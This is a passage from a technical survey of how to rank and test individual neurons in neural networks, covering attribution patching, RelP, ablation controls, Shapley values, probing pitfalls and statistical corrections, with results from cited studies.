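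Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on GoogLeNet, an image classifier with 5,484 channels in the layers they studied, and on a small convolutional network that classifies the sentiment of reviews. They compared it with activation alone, gradient times activation, and internal influence, which is the average gradient along the path, not multiplied by the activation. The first two columns of results give the correlation between each score and the effect of ablating single channels, over 100 inputs per network. For the last two columns, they trained a linear classifier on the highest-scoring channels and measured its accuracy at distinguishing five kinds of image.

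| Score | Ablation, images | Ablation, sentiment | Accuracy, 5 channels | Accuracy, 20 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 | 68.9% | 87.8% |

Gradient times activation best predicted the effects of ablating single channels. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this partly an artefact, because ablating one channel at a time is much like computing a gradient. That similarity is an advantage, however, when shortlisting neurons to ablate one by one. Conductance did better in the classifier test, especially with few channels, but that test is weaker evidence that the network uses the channels, because it measures what they encode.

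They also removed channels cumulatively from GoogLeNet. Removing an average of 3.7 high-conductance channels changed the predicted label, and only three of the 100 images needed more than ten. Removing the ten channels with the highest internal influence changed the label for only five images. A comparison with gradient times activation, the stronger competing method, would have been more informative.

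Shrikumar and colleagues found little benefit from integrating gradients in a network that recognises handwritten digits. They ablated many neurons together and compared the change in the output with the sum of the neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 255.5 for integrated gradients and 255.3 for the gradient times the difference from the baseline. Integrated gradients took 564 seconds with ten steps, while the simpler score took 14 seconds. They still advise against the simpler score in most cases because of saturation.

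### Attribution patching

Activation patching replaces a neuron's activation with its value on a second input. For example, one can run a model on "The parents" and insert an activation from "The parent" to see whether the neuron affects the choice between "are" and "is". Attribution patching estimates the result without making the replacement:

effect ≈ (h on the second input − h on the original) × ∂F/∂h on the original

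The first-order term of a Taylor expansion estimates how much the output would change if a neuron's activation on one input were replaced with its activation on a second input. The term is the second activation minus the first, multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to the neuron's activation on the first input. If the second activation is replaced with zero, the estimate is gradient times activation with the sign reversed. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every neuron.

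Saturation remains a problem, and Kramár and colleagues describe a second one, cancellation. A neuron can affect the output directly and also through later layers, in opposite directions. If the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.8, the total is 0.2. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 4 percent shrinks the estimated total to 0.008, and the neuron drops far down the ranking. To reduce this error, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which requires an extra backward pass per layer. They recommend this for a single pair of prompts. For neurons scored over many pairs, they consider plain attribution patching good enough, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

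They also advise patching the top-ranked neurons afterwards. This identifies neurons whose estimates were too high, but misses important neurons that were ranked near the bottom.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of attribution patching's error to nonlinearities in the rest of the network, rather than at the unit itself. Zhang and Wang add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, ½ × δ² × ∂²F/∂h², where δ is the change in activation. This cut the error by 72 to 90 percent for attention heads and by 56 to 67 percent for MLP neurons measured before their nonlinearity. For MLP neurons measured after it, the error fell by only 2 to 7 percent, which they attribute to the output being nearly linear in these activations. Kramár and colleagues measure neurons after the nonlinearity for the same reason.

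With the same amount of compute, a version that applies the correction in five steps tied with integrated gradients on seven of nine tasks and was more accurate on the other two. The benefit varied by task. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the error for the five most important components from 19.8 to 3.5 percent when the model had to identify who receives an object in a sentence, but only from 53.2 to 48.7 percent on factual questions.

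The second-order term can also be used to identify first-order estimates that may be inaccurate. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate and flag a component if the ratio exceeds 0.3. In Pythia-410M, this flagged 40 percent of the components, including 89 percent of those whose estimates were wrong by more than half. Most flagged estimates were not that wrong, so the flag is better for choosing what to recheck than for discarding neurons.

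Using more prompts may not remove these errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a few components account for most of the error and that each component's error is consistent across prompts of the same task. They therefore patch a few well-chosen components exactly and use the measured errors to correct the other estimates.

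### RelP and the backward pass

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing an output among a network's inputs. The forward pass stays the same, but the backward pass treats some quantities in each layer as constants.

| Part of the transformer | Change in the backward pass |
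|---|---|
| SiLU(x) = x × σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1 | Hold σ(x) constant |
| Normalisation, which divides a vector by its overall size | Hold the divisor constant |
| Attention, a weighted sum over positions | Hold the weights constant |
| Product of two factors in a gated MLP | Halve the gradient through each factor |

Each rule prevents a specific error. SiLU has its lowest point near x = −1.28, where its output is −0.28 but its gradient is 0, so gradient times activation is also 0. Holding σ(x) constant at 0.22 gives a score of −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, which matches the output. Doubling a vector leaves its normalised version unchanged, so without the normalisation rule, the scores of its coordinates sum to about zero. In a product such as 2 × 3 = 6, each factor gets an ordinary score of 6, for a total of 12, and halving the scores restores the total to 6. Arora and colleagues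 prove that, for Llama-style layers and a zero baseline, RelP satisfies completeness with a single backward pass.

RelP does not solve every case of saturation. ReLU multiplies its input by either 0 or 1, and this multiplier is already its gradient, so holding it constant changes nothing. RelP would therefore still give 0 in the earlier saturation example. Because RelP holds the attention weights constant, its score also omits any effect a neuron has by changing which positions the model attends to.

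Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences about who receives an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's advantage was smaller for attention outputs. Each score sums over all dimensions of an output, so these results are not direct evidence about single neurons. Arora and colleagues tested neurons directly in Llama-3.1-8B and found that RelP selected better sets of MLP neurons for subject–verb agreement than integrated gradients did with ten backward passes. On a benchmark of larger components, however, RelP only tied on average with attribution patching applied to the connections between them.

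### Choices that change the ranking

**Output quantity.** The difference between two answers' logits is better than a single logit for finding neurons that choose between the answers. A logit is the model's raw score for a word before conversion to probabilities. Suppose neuron A raises the logits of both "is" and "are" by 2, while neuron B raises the logit of "is" by 1 and lowers that of "are" by 1. A has the larger effect on the logit of "is" (2 against 1), but B has the larger effect on the difference between the two logits (2 against 0). Ranking by the single logit also picks up neurons that favour verbs in general.

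The log-probability compares the correct word with every alternative. Kramár and colleagues prefer it when several continuations are plausible, because a logit difference depends on the alternative chosen. On a single input, the gradients of the probability p and the log-probability rank neurons identically, because they differ only by a factor of p. Rankings based on averages over several inputs can differ, because the gradient of the probability gives less weight to inputs where p is low. When no specific answer is of interest, Arora and colleagues use the sum of the five highest logits.

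**Baseline.** Suppose neuron A has an activation of 5 on both "The parents" and "The parent", neuron B has an activation of 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and both have a gradient of 1. With a zero baseline, A scores 5 and B scores 1. With "The parent" as the baseline, A scores 0 and B scores 1. A zero baseline therefore finds neurons that support the output in general, and a matched prompt finds those that account for the difference between the two prompts. A zero baseline also has the advantage of not needing a second prompt.

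The estimate also depends on which of the two prompts supplies the gradient. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) evaluates RelP on the altered prompt, whereas Jafari and colleagues evaluate it on the original. In the saturation example, where the true effect is 1, the gradient at h = 2 gives an estimate of 0 and the gradient at h = 0 gives an estimate of 2.

A ranking from one input describes only that input. Scores can be averaged over many inputs, but positive and negative effects can then cancel. If neuron A has an effect of +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the rest, its average is 0, and it ranks below a neuron B with a steady effect of 0.3. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging, which ranks A first but also stops random errors from canceling. With either average, a neuron that matters only for prompts containing one particular name can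 rank low.

**Positions.** Summing over positions can also cancel opposite effects, while taking the largest value favours positions with large scores. Arora and colleagues avoid pooling by scoring each neuron at each position. In prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", the highest-scoring neuron at the subject was related to plural subjects and scored 0.15. More than ten neurons scored higher than this at the last position, where late layers prepare the verb. A pooled ranking would put these neurons first and could hide the ones that detect whether the subject is singular or plural. Keeping positions separate is the safer default when the prompts share a template. In free text, the same position plays a different role in each sentence, so some pooling is unavoidable.

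### Scoring neurons for a concept by its words

Gradient scores need a specific output, which is awkward for a broad concept such as hate speech. *NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) averages the last-layer activations of GPT-2 Large over 2,000 hateful sentences into one "concept vector" and feeds it to the model as if it were a word. It then ablates each MLP neuron in turn and adds up the absolute changes in the log-probabilities of a list of hate-related words. This uses no gradients, but it needs only one ablation per neuron instead of one per neuron for every sentence. *NEAT* calculates the changes by sending the layer's output straight to the final prediction step, so the score leaves out effects through later layers.

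They compared their top ten neurons with the top ten from seven other scores: the drop in log-probability when a neuron is ablated on one sentence, two measures of how strongly its contribution favours the target word, the size of its output weights, the size of its activation, the product of these two sizes, and the activation divided by the target word's rank. They then ablated each set of neurons and measured the average probability of the correct last word in ten hateful sentences, which was 0.000005 with their method, 0.007 with activation size, 0.10 with single-sentence ablation, and 0.99 with weight size.

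This is a large effect, but it may not be specific to hate speech. The average log-probability fell to −12.2, which is worse than the −10.8 expected from guessing at random among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. Removing these ten neurons may have damaged the model's predictions on all text, and the test included no neutral sentences to rule this out. The seven methods used for comparison also did not include attribution patching, integrated gradients or RelP, so the result cannot show that the method improves on gradients.

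Their evidence on gender is more specific. Removing 11 neurons selected for male stereotypes reduced the model's accuracy on biographies of men from 98 to 5 percent and raised its accuracy on biographies of women from 95 to 99 percent. Part of that rise is automatic, because the model had to favour either masculine or feminine words and the masculine ones were suppressed. Still, if the removal had damaged the model generally, it would be unlikely to classify biographies of women almost perfectly.

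## Testing a ranking with ablation and controls

If a ranking correctly identifies the 50 neurons that matter most for a task, removing them should damage performance on the task more than removing 50 others. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that work on single neurons has relied too much on intuition and too little on hypotheses that an experiment could refute. To state such a hypothesis for a ranking, the researcher only has to decide in advance which neurons to remove, how to measure the damage, and what to compare it with.

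### Necessity, specificity and sufficiency

The test needs inputs that played no part in the ranking, because a neuron can rank high by chance on the inputs used for scoring. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, for example, selects neurons on 1,000 examples of a task and tests them on 200 others. A full test has six steps:

1. Measure the intact network's performance on the task.
2. Ablate the top k neurons and measure again, for values of k such as 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100.
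3. Repeat this with the bottom k neurons.
4. Repeat it with about 30 random sets of k neurons, each with as many neurons from every layer as the top k.
5. Measure the effect of the same ablations on an unrelated task.
6. Keep only the top k neurons, ablate all the others in the layers under study, and compare the result with keeping k random neurons.

A plot of the damage against k then has one curve for the top neurons, one for the bottom neurons and a band for the random sets. If the ranking is good, the top curve rises early and well above the band. The bottom curve is a weaker check because most neurons in a large network may matter little for the task, so ablating the bottom 30 will often do as little damage as ablating a random 30. A bottom curve above the band suggests that the ranking has put important neurons last, for instance because neurons that are active only when the concept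 is absent got low scores.

The random sets are there because removing any neurons can cost some performance. They need to match the layers of the top neurons, since some layers are more fragile than others. If the top 50 all come from the second layer and the random sets come from the whole network, the difference in damage may reflect the layer and not the ranking. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* matches its random sets by number and type of unit, and defines

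necessity = (accuracy with a random set ablated − accuracy with the chosen set ablated) / accuracy of the intact network

If accuracy is 80 percent in the intact network, 72 percent after ablating a random set of neurons, and 24 percent after ablating the top-ranked neurons, necessity is (72 − 24)/80 = 0.6.

A ranking should be compared with many random sets of neurons, because a single set may happen to include an important neuron. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) compares a candidate set of components with many random ones and counts how often the candidate does better. The same count works for a ranking. Suppose ablating the top 50 neurons hurts performance more than ablating any of 29 random sets. If this were true for only 90 percent of random sets in general, the probability of seeing it for all 29 would be 0.9^29, or about 0.047. That is low enough to reject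 that possibility at the usual 5 percent level.

If an ablation hurts performance on every task, the drop on the main task is weak evidence that the ablated neurons are specific to it. Ablating the ten hate-speech neurons in GPT-2 Large may have caused this kind of general damage. The unrelated task in step 5 should be about as hard as the main one, because a damaged model can still do an easy task when it can no longer do a harder one.

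*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures specificity on six tasks, from addition to school science questions, in five language models with two to four billion parameters. For each example, it selects the top 10 percent of MLP neurons by attribution, then ablates the neurons selected in at least half of a task's examples. With a version of attribution patching that uses integrated gradients, ablating a task's own neurons reduced accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than ablating those of the other tasks. With RelP, the gap was 26.8 points. When the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the gaps were only 0.7 and 5.4 points, so those larger units were important but mostly shared between tasks. However, ablating the neurons selected for one task, naming who receives an object, did not change accuracy on that task.

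However, these neurons made up only about 4 percent of a typical example's list, so most of the neurons ranked highly for one addition problem did not recur in half of the others. Requiring neurons to recur in 85 percent of the examples instead of half reduced their necessity from about 51 points to between 5 and 19. A single ranking for a whole task can therefore contain important and specific neurons but omit most of those that matter for any one input.

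Step 6 tests sufficiency, which is whether the network still performs the task when only the top k neurons are working. Sufficiency is always relative to the parts of the network left intact. Tests that keep 100 MLP neurons in a transformer usually leave the attention blocks and the residual stream running, so success does not show that the 100 neurons perform the task alone. The comparison with random neurons is again essential, because a network with two possible answers can be right half the time by chance. Keeping so few neurons also requires replacing thousands of activations at once, which makes the choice of replacement value more important.

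### What to put in place of an activation

Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a dataset. Resampling inserts the neuron's value from another input. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) adds peak ablation, which sets the activation to the neuron's most common value. This value is the middle of the fullest bin when the activations are sorted into narrow bins.

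Which of these values is normal depends on the neuron. For example, neuron A's activation might be 0 on 60 percent of inputs and 10 on the rest, while neuron B's always stays between 7 and 9, most often near 8.

| Replacement | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, a common value | 0, which never occurs |
| Mean | 4, which never occurs | About 8, a common value |
| Peak | 0, a common value | About 8, a common value |
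| Resampled | 0 or 10, both common | 7 to 9, all of which occur |

Replacing an activation with a value that never normally occurs is a problem because the later layers were trained only on values that do. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) notes that an unusual zero can itself act as a strong signal. The risk is large in transformers, where every block reads from the same residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing a component irrelevant to the task can disturb later components that are relevant. The irrelevant component then looks important. In that paper's experiments, maintaining good performance required keeping more components with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

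Resampling avoids impossible values for a single neuron but can create impossible combinations. If a neuron's value comes from a sentence with a plural subject while every other neuron still reflects a singular one, the network is in a state that no sentence would produce.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate these effects. Deletion is the loss of the information that the unit carried about the input. Spoofing is the damage from false or contradictory information in the replacement value. Only deletion measures the unit's importance. To minimise spoofing, they replace the unit's value with the constant that does the least damage on average:

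a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss between the ablated network's output and the original output

There is no formula for a*, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. Replacing a unit's activation with any constant removes all of the unit's information about the input, so if one constant does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from the constant itself.

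Li and Janson tested this on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using sentences about who receives an object. For the median component, ablation with the best constant did 11.1 percent as much damage as ablation with zero, 33.0 percent as much as with the mean and 17.7 percent as much as with resampling. By this measure, nearly nine tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation was an artefact. The numbers might differ for single neurons, which they did not test here. The method also has to fit a constant for every unit or set, which is slow for thousands of neurons. One should also balance the answers in the data, because a constant that always favours the most common answer could make an important neuron look dispensable.

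Pochinkov and colleagues compared the simpler replacements on four transformers. They ablated random neurons, rather than ranked ones, in steps of 10 percent and looked for the replacement that did the least damage. Their neurons were the values inside an attention block just before its final projection, not MLP neurons. The table gives accuracy with half of these neurons ablated for Mistral 7B at predicting the next word, a vision transformer (ViT) at classifying images, and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, at predicting hidden words.

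| Replacement | Mistral 7B | ViT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact) | 60.1% | 80.3% | 73.0% |
| Peak | 51.3% | 47.7% | 52.6% |
| Mean | 49.7% | 48.7% | 51.1% |
| Zero | 48.0% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Resampled (best version) | 27.0% | 39.3% | 24.8% |

Peak ablation did slightly better in the two language models, while the differences between peak, mean and zero ablation in the vision transformer were within the noise. But with 90 percent of the neurons ablated, zero ablation beat peak ablation in RoBERTa (11.2 percent versus 6.4 percent). The three constants probably gave such similar results because most of these neurons have activations spread symmetrically around zero, so their mean and peak are close to zero. The result may not carry over to MLP neurons, whose nonlinearity makes their activations lopsided.

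Resampling did much worse, partly because Pochinkov and colleagues took the replacement values from random characters, random tokens, model-generated text or random pixels. Values from ordinary inputs of the same kind would probably do less damage.

Mean ablation is a reasonable default for ranking tests, with peak ablation as an alternative for neurons like A. Zero is acceptable where it is a common value, as it is for many ReLU neurons. The test is worth running with at least two replacement values, since a ranking that beats its random controls with only one may do so because of that value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeated its zero ablations with the mean, and its conclusions held.

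### Redundant neurons and Shapley values

Even with a perfect replacement value, ablating neurons one at a time can miss those that matter most. Suppose the output is max(a, b), where a and b are the activations of two neurons and both equal 1. Setting either activation to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 reduces it to 0. Single ablations therefore give each neuron a score of 0, although the output depends entirely on the pair.

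The opposite error occurs with min(a, b). Ablating either neuron removes the whole output, so each gets a score of 1 and the scores sum to twice the output.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, gives each neuron one half in both cases. It is the neuron's average contribution over all orders of adding the neurons to an empty network. With max(a, b), adding a first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding b afterwards changes nothing. In the reverse order, b gets the full credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each neuron (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and the scores sum to the output.

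For n neurons, the Shapley value of neuron i is

φ(i) = (1/n) × Σ [V(S with i) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

where V(S) is the network's performance when only the neurons in S are working, the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied this to the channels of image networks. They chose the formula because no other way of dividing the performance has three properties at once. Neurons that never make a difference get 0, interchangeable neurons get equal scores, and the scores for two performance measures add up to the score for their sum.

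An exact calculation for Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 channels, would require testing 2^17,216 subnetworks. Ghorbani and Zou used three shortcuts:

- **Random orders.** They put the channels in a random order, replaced them with their means one after another, and credited each channel with the drop in accuracy at its turn. The average over many orders approaches the Shapley value.
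- **Early stopping.** Once accuracy had fallen below a threshold, they stopped and counted the remaining contributions as zero. This made the calculation almost ten times faster.
- **Selective sampling.** They kept a confidence interval for every channel and continued sampling only those that might still fall on either side of the cut-off for the top 100. In a smaller network, this reduced the number of samples by another factor of about ten, and the results had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those of the slower method.

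Replacing the ten channels of Inception-v3 with the highest Shapley values reduced its accuracy from 74 to 38 percent, and replacing the top 20 reduced it to 8 percent. Replacing 20 random channels had no effect. Reducing accuracy to chance took about twice as many channels when they were ranked by conductance. For the class "carousel", removing the top 20 channels reduced accuracy to 8 percent with Shapley values and to 40 percent with conductance.

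A stricter random control would match channels by layer, because the top 100 channels came disproportionately from early layers, which affect all later ones. Ghorbani and Zou did not report doing this. The comparison with conductance also somewhat favours Shapley values, because both they and the test measure the effect of replacing channels with their means. Still, the choice of layer alone is unlikely to explain a 66-point effect from 20 of 17,216 channels.

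Ranking neurons by Shapley value also does not identify the most damaging sets to remove. As with elastic-net weights, copies share the credit, so if ten copies together contribute 1, each gets 0.1 and ranks below a separate neuron that contributes 0.3. Removing all ten copies does more damage than removing that neuron, but removing only nine does none. On the plot of damage against k, such a group appears as a flat stretch followed by a sudden rise, so the plot should extend beyond the first few values of k.

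A redundant neuron can also be sufficient without being necessary. If a network computes max(a, b), keeping only a preserves the output, and so does keeping only b, so either neuron alone passes a sufficiency test as a complete account of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyses an equivalent example and proves that looking for the smallest sufficient set does not solve the problem, because a and b are tied. Switching each neuron on separately shows that both matter. On an input where both are 0, setting either to 1 raises the output to 1, and only an account that includes both neurons predicts both results. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose the redundant neurons.

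### How a good probe can hide a bad ranking

Many studies of language networks have tested a neuron ranking by training a probe on the top k neurons and treating its accuracy as a measure of the ranking, without changing the network. Antverg and Belinkov point out that this accuracy also depends on the quality of the probe, and that it measures what the neurons encode rather than what the network uses.

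To separate the effect of the probe from that of the ranking, they tested seven rankings with both a linear and a Gaussian probe. One ranking came from the weights of a linear probe, one from the greedy search with a Gaussian probe, and one from the difference of means. The other four were the reverse of each of these and a random order. They ran the tests on 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in multilingual BERT, covering nine languages, 13 attributes and three layers.

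In almost half of the combinations, each ranking beat the random order and the random order beat each reversed ranking, as expected. The rest showed one of two patterns. In one, the Gaussian probe with a random or even a reversed ranking was more accurate than the linear probe with its own best neurons. In the other, the Gaussian probe did so badly that the linear probe beat it even when the linear probe used reversed rankings. A researcher who compared only the two complete methods would have attributed the difference in accuracy to the rankings, when it came from the probes.

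Part of the Gaussian probe's advantage was memorisation. Antverg and Belinkov assigned random labels to words and measured how well each probe learned them. Beyond a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian probe was consistently less selective than the linear probe, meaning that the gap between its accuracy on real labels and on random ones was smaller. Its ranking was still useful for choosing small sets of neurons, on which the linear probe was more accurate than on sets chosen by its own ranking. For larger sets, the linear probe's own ranking was better.

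Fan and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy can be weak evidence of a ranking's quality. When they probed BERT for parts of speech, accuracy was 81 percent with 30 random neurons and 92 percent with 100, compared with 95 to 98 percent with 100 neurons from the rankings they tested. A probing test therefore needs a random set of the same size for comparison, just as an ablation test does.

For the second pitfall, Antverg and Belinkov changed the activations and recorded which words the model predicted. They could usually zero about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, before the model made more mistakes. Its additional mistakes tended to be common words or punctuation, rather than the same word with a different tense or number.

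They therefore moved each chosen neuron towards the other value of the attribute:

new activation = old activation + α × (average for the target value − average for the current value)

The factor α ranged from 8 for the top-ranked neuron down to 0 for the last. An intervention succeeded only when the model predicted the same word with a different value of the attribute, such as "made" instead of "makes". For Spanish gender in layer 2, moving the 50 neurons ranked highest by difference of means succeeded in 37 percent of cases, with a total error rate of 49 percent. Zeroing the same 50 neurons never succeeded and produced errors in 1 percent of cases.

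The table gives the success rate in layer 12 at the point where moving more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons in brackets.

| Attribute | Linear probe | Gaussian probe | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The difference of means usually achieved more with fewer neurons, but the test is biased towards it. The intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its averages, and the ranking orders neurons by the size of that difference, so its top 50 are the 50 that the intervention moves furthest. This bias affects the comparison between the two probe-based rankings less. The Gaussian ranking, which was better for small sets in probing, did worse than the linear one in eight of nine combinations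 of attribute and layer for English tense and Spanish number and gender. This result is better evidence that the neurons which encode an attribute well are not always the ones the network uses.

### Whether agreement between rankings is evidence

If no single test is reliable, one could look for neurons that several methods agree on. Fan and colleagues borrowed this idea from voting theory. They compared six methods: the difference of means, IoU, linear probes with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or both, and the Gaussian probe. They scored each method by the average overlap between its top neurons and those of the other five. A second score gave more weight to neurons near the top of many lists. They tested the methods on parts of speech, semantic tags and phrase types in three transformers.

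The headline overlap of more than 60 percent applies only to the pairs of methods that agreed most. In BERT, the difference of means shared 66 percent of its top neurons with the elastic-net probe, and the elastic-net probe shared 64 percent with the L1 probe. The L2 probe shared at most 29 percent with any other method, and IoU and the difference of means shared at most 30 percent. The Gaussian ranking had little in common with any of them. Two random selections overlapped by less than 3 percent.

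An overlap of 66 percent between a simple difference of averages and a trained probe is far beyond chance, so neither list is just noise. But the overlap is much weaker evidence that the neurons matter, because all six methods measure encoding from the same activations and labels, and can all select the same neuron even if the network does not use it.

The votes are not independent either, because three of the six methods are the same linear classifier with different penalties. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods could form a "lobby" and lower the score of a method that finds different but equally good neurons. They recommend including diverse methods and checking the pairwise overlaps, which would expose a lobby but could not show whether its rankings are correct.

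Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. Of the four rankings that Fan and colleagues tested with a probe, the L2 probe's gave the highest accuracy, yet it came fourth of the six methods in the vote. If a network has many near copies of a neuron, two methods can choose different copies and both be right. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* gives an example with causal rankings. Its two attribution methods chose sets of MLP neurons for the same task that shared only 16 percent of their combined neurons, yet both sets were task-specific when ablated. Agreement is therefore useful for choosing which neurons to test first, but it cannot replace testing them.

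### False positives in large searches

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. This happened because they tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that interpretability researchers can make the same mistake, and ranking neurons is an obvious case.

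BERT's 12 layers have 9,216 dimensions in total. If none of them had anything to do with a concept, a test at the 5 percent level would still select about 460. There are two standard corrections:

- **Bonferroni** divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/9,216, or about 0.000005. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5 percent, but it can miss many real effects.
- **Benjamini–Hochberg** limits the expected share of false positives among the selected neurons. If 200 neurons have p-values below 0.001, chance would account for about nine of them, which is less than 5 percent of 200, so all 200 pass.

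Luck inflates the top scores for both ablation effects and correlations, and a correction does not fix this. Researchers should therefore report only the scores that the selected neurons get on new inputs.

With enough data, moreover, even trivial effects pass any correction. A correlation of 0.02 over 100,000 words has a p-value far below the Bonferroni threshold above. A more demanding comparison is with a network that cannot have learned the concept, such as one with the same architecture and random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes the following test. Apply the whole method to the trained network and to B randomly initialised copies, and compute

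p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. For a ranking, the test could compare the best neuron's score in each network. This also corrects for the number of neurons searched, because every random network has as many neurons that could score high by luck.

The paper tried this on probes of whole BERT layers, with 100 networks that had random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers of the trained model gave significantly better results than the random networks. Random weights do not erase the information about which words are in the sentence, and a probe can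 predict a lot from the words alone. These results are about layers, but a neuron that responds to certain words could get a high score for the same reason.

Other controls remove different explanations for a high score, and some take no more than a few seconds.

| Control | What it means if the real ranking scores clearly higher |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations are related to the concept |
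| Random weights | Training strengthened this relation |
| Random weights but trained word embeddings | The relation goes beyond what the embeddings supply |
| Random rotation of a layer's activations | The concept lines up with single neurons, not just with some direction in the layer |

The rotation is especially relevant to claims about individual neurons, and researchers can apply it to activations they have already recorded. It mixes the neurons but preserves everything a linear probe could read from the whole layer. If the top coordinates after rotation score as high as the top neurons did, the layer contains the concept, but its individual neurons capture it no better than mixtures of neurons do.

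Random networks are less useful as controls for ablation, since an untrained network has no performance to lose. The matched random sets of neurons serve as the control instead.

### Testing a neuron's label

After ranking and ablation, researchers usually label the top neurons, often by looking at the inputs that activate them most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect those inputs account for. They zeroed the channels of ResNet-50, an image classifier, one at a time and recorded the change in accuracy and loss for every image. On average, the 0.2 percent of images with the highest activation accounted for only 1.5 percent of a channel's total effect, and the top 10 percent accounted for 31 percent. Their totals ignore the sign of each effect, so small disturbances from the zeroing itself may inflate the share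 of the other images. Even so, a label based on a few dozen top images is a guess about most of what the channel does.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested labels that GPT-4 had written for MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. The study sampled 300 neurons from the 0.6 percent whose labels had scored best in the original labelling project. These neurons were active on 64 percent of the test phrases that fitted their label, and only half of the phrases that activated them fitted it. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday" in the test sentences, and also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia.

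To test whether the network uses the neuron as the label implies, they used interchange interventions. For a neuron labelled "years", the procedure is:

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. Check whether the model now predicts 2001 instead of 2024.

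An interchange intervention is activation patching that tests a specific prediction. In an ablation test, any wrong answer counts as damage, so a neuron can seem important because removing it disrupts the model in general. An interchange intervention succeeds only if the model gives the one answer that the label predicts, here 2001, which general disruption is very unlikely to produce.

Huang and colleagues tried two tasks per concept and swapped growing shares of the neurons in a layer, starting with those whose GPT-4 labels fitted the concept best. For most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as random ones. The exception was numbers, where they had more effect than random neurons but far less than neurons chosen by the correlation between their activation and the relevant words. In the first layer, swapping the top 20 percent of neurons by correlation produced 80 percent of the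 effect of swapping the whole layer. This is strong evidence against the labels, since a simple correlation found effective neurons in the same layers.

They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. This is weaker evidence against single neurons because several neurons may carry the same information. If ten neurons carry the year and nine still indicate 2023, the model will probably answer 2024 even if the tenth neuron's label is correct. Swapping the top k neurons together accounts for this redundancy, with swaps of random sets of the same size for comparison.

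## What was found in recurrent networks

Researchers found single neurons with large and specific effects in LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language processing before transformers. A neuron here is one coordinate of an LSTM's cell state or hidden state.

### Quotes, line lengths and indentation

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. They coloured the text by the value of each memory cell to look for patterns. One cell started high at the beginning of each line and decayed with every character, so its value indicated how long the line was. Others switched on inside quotation marks or comments, and one grew stronger as the code's indentation deepened.

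One cell kept track of a quotation for about 230 characters, although training had propagated errors back through only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that it learned from shorter quotations and generalised to longer ones. They also measured how often each gate was nearly open (above 0.9) or nearly closed (below 0.1). Some forget gates were nearly open almost all the time, so their cells kept most of their contents from one character to the next.

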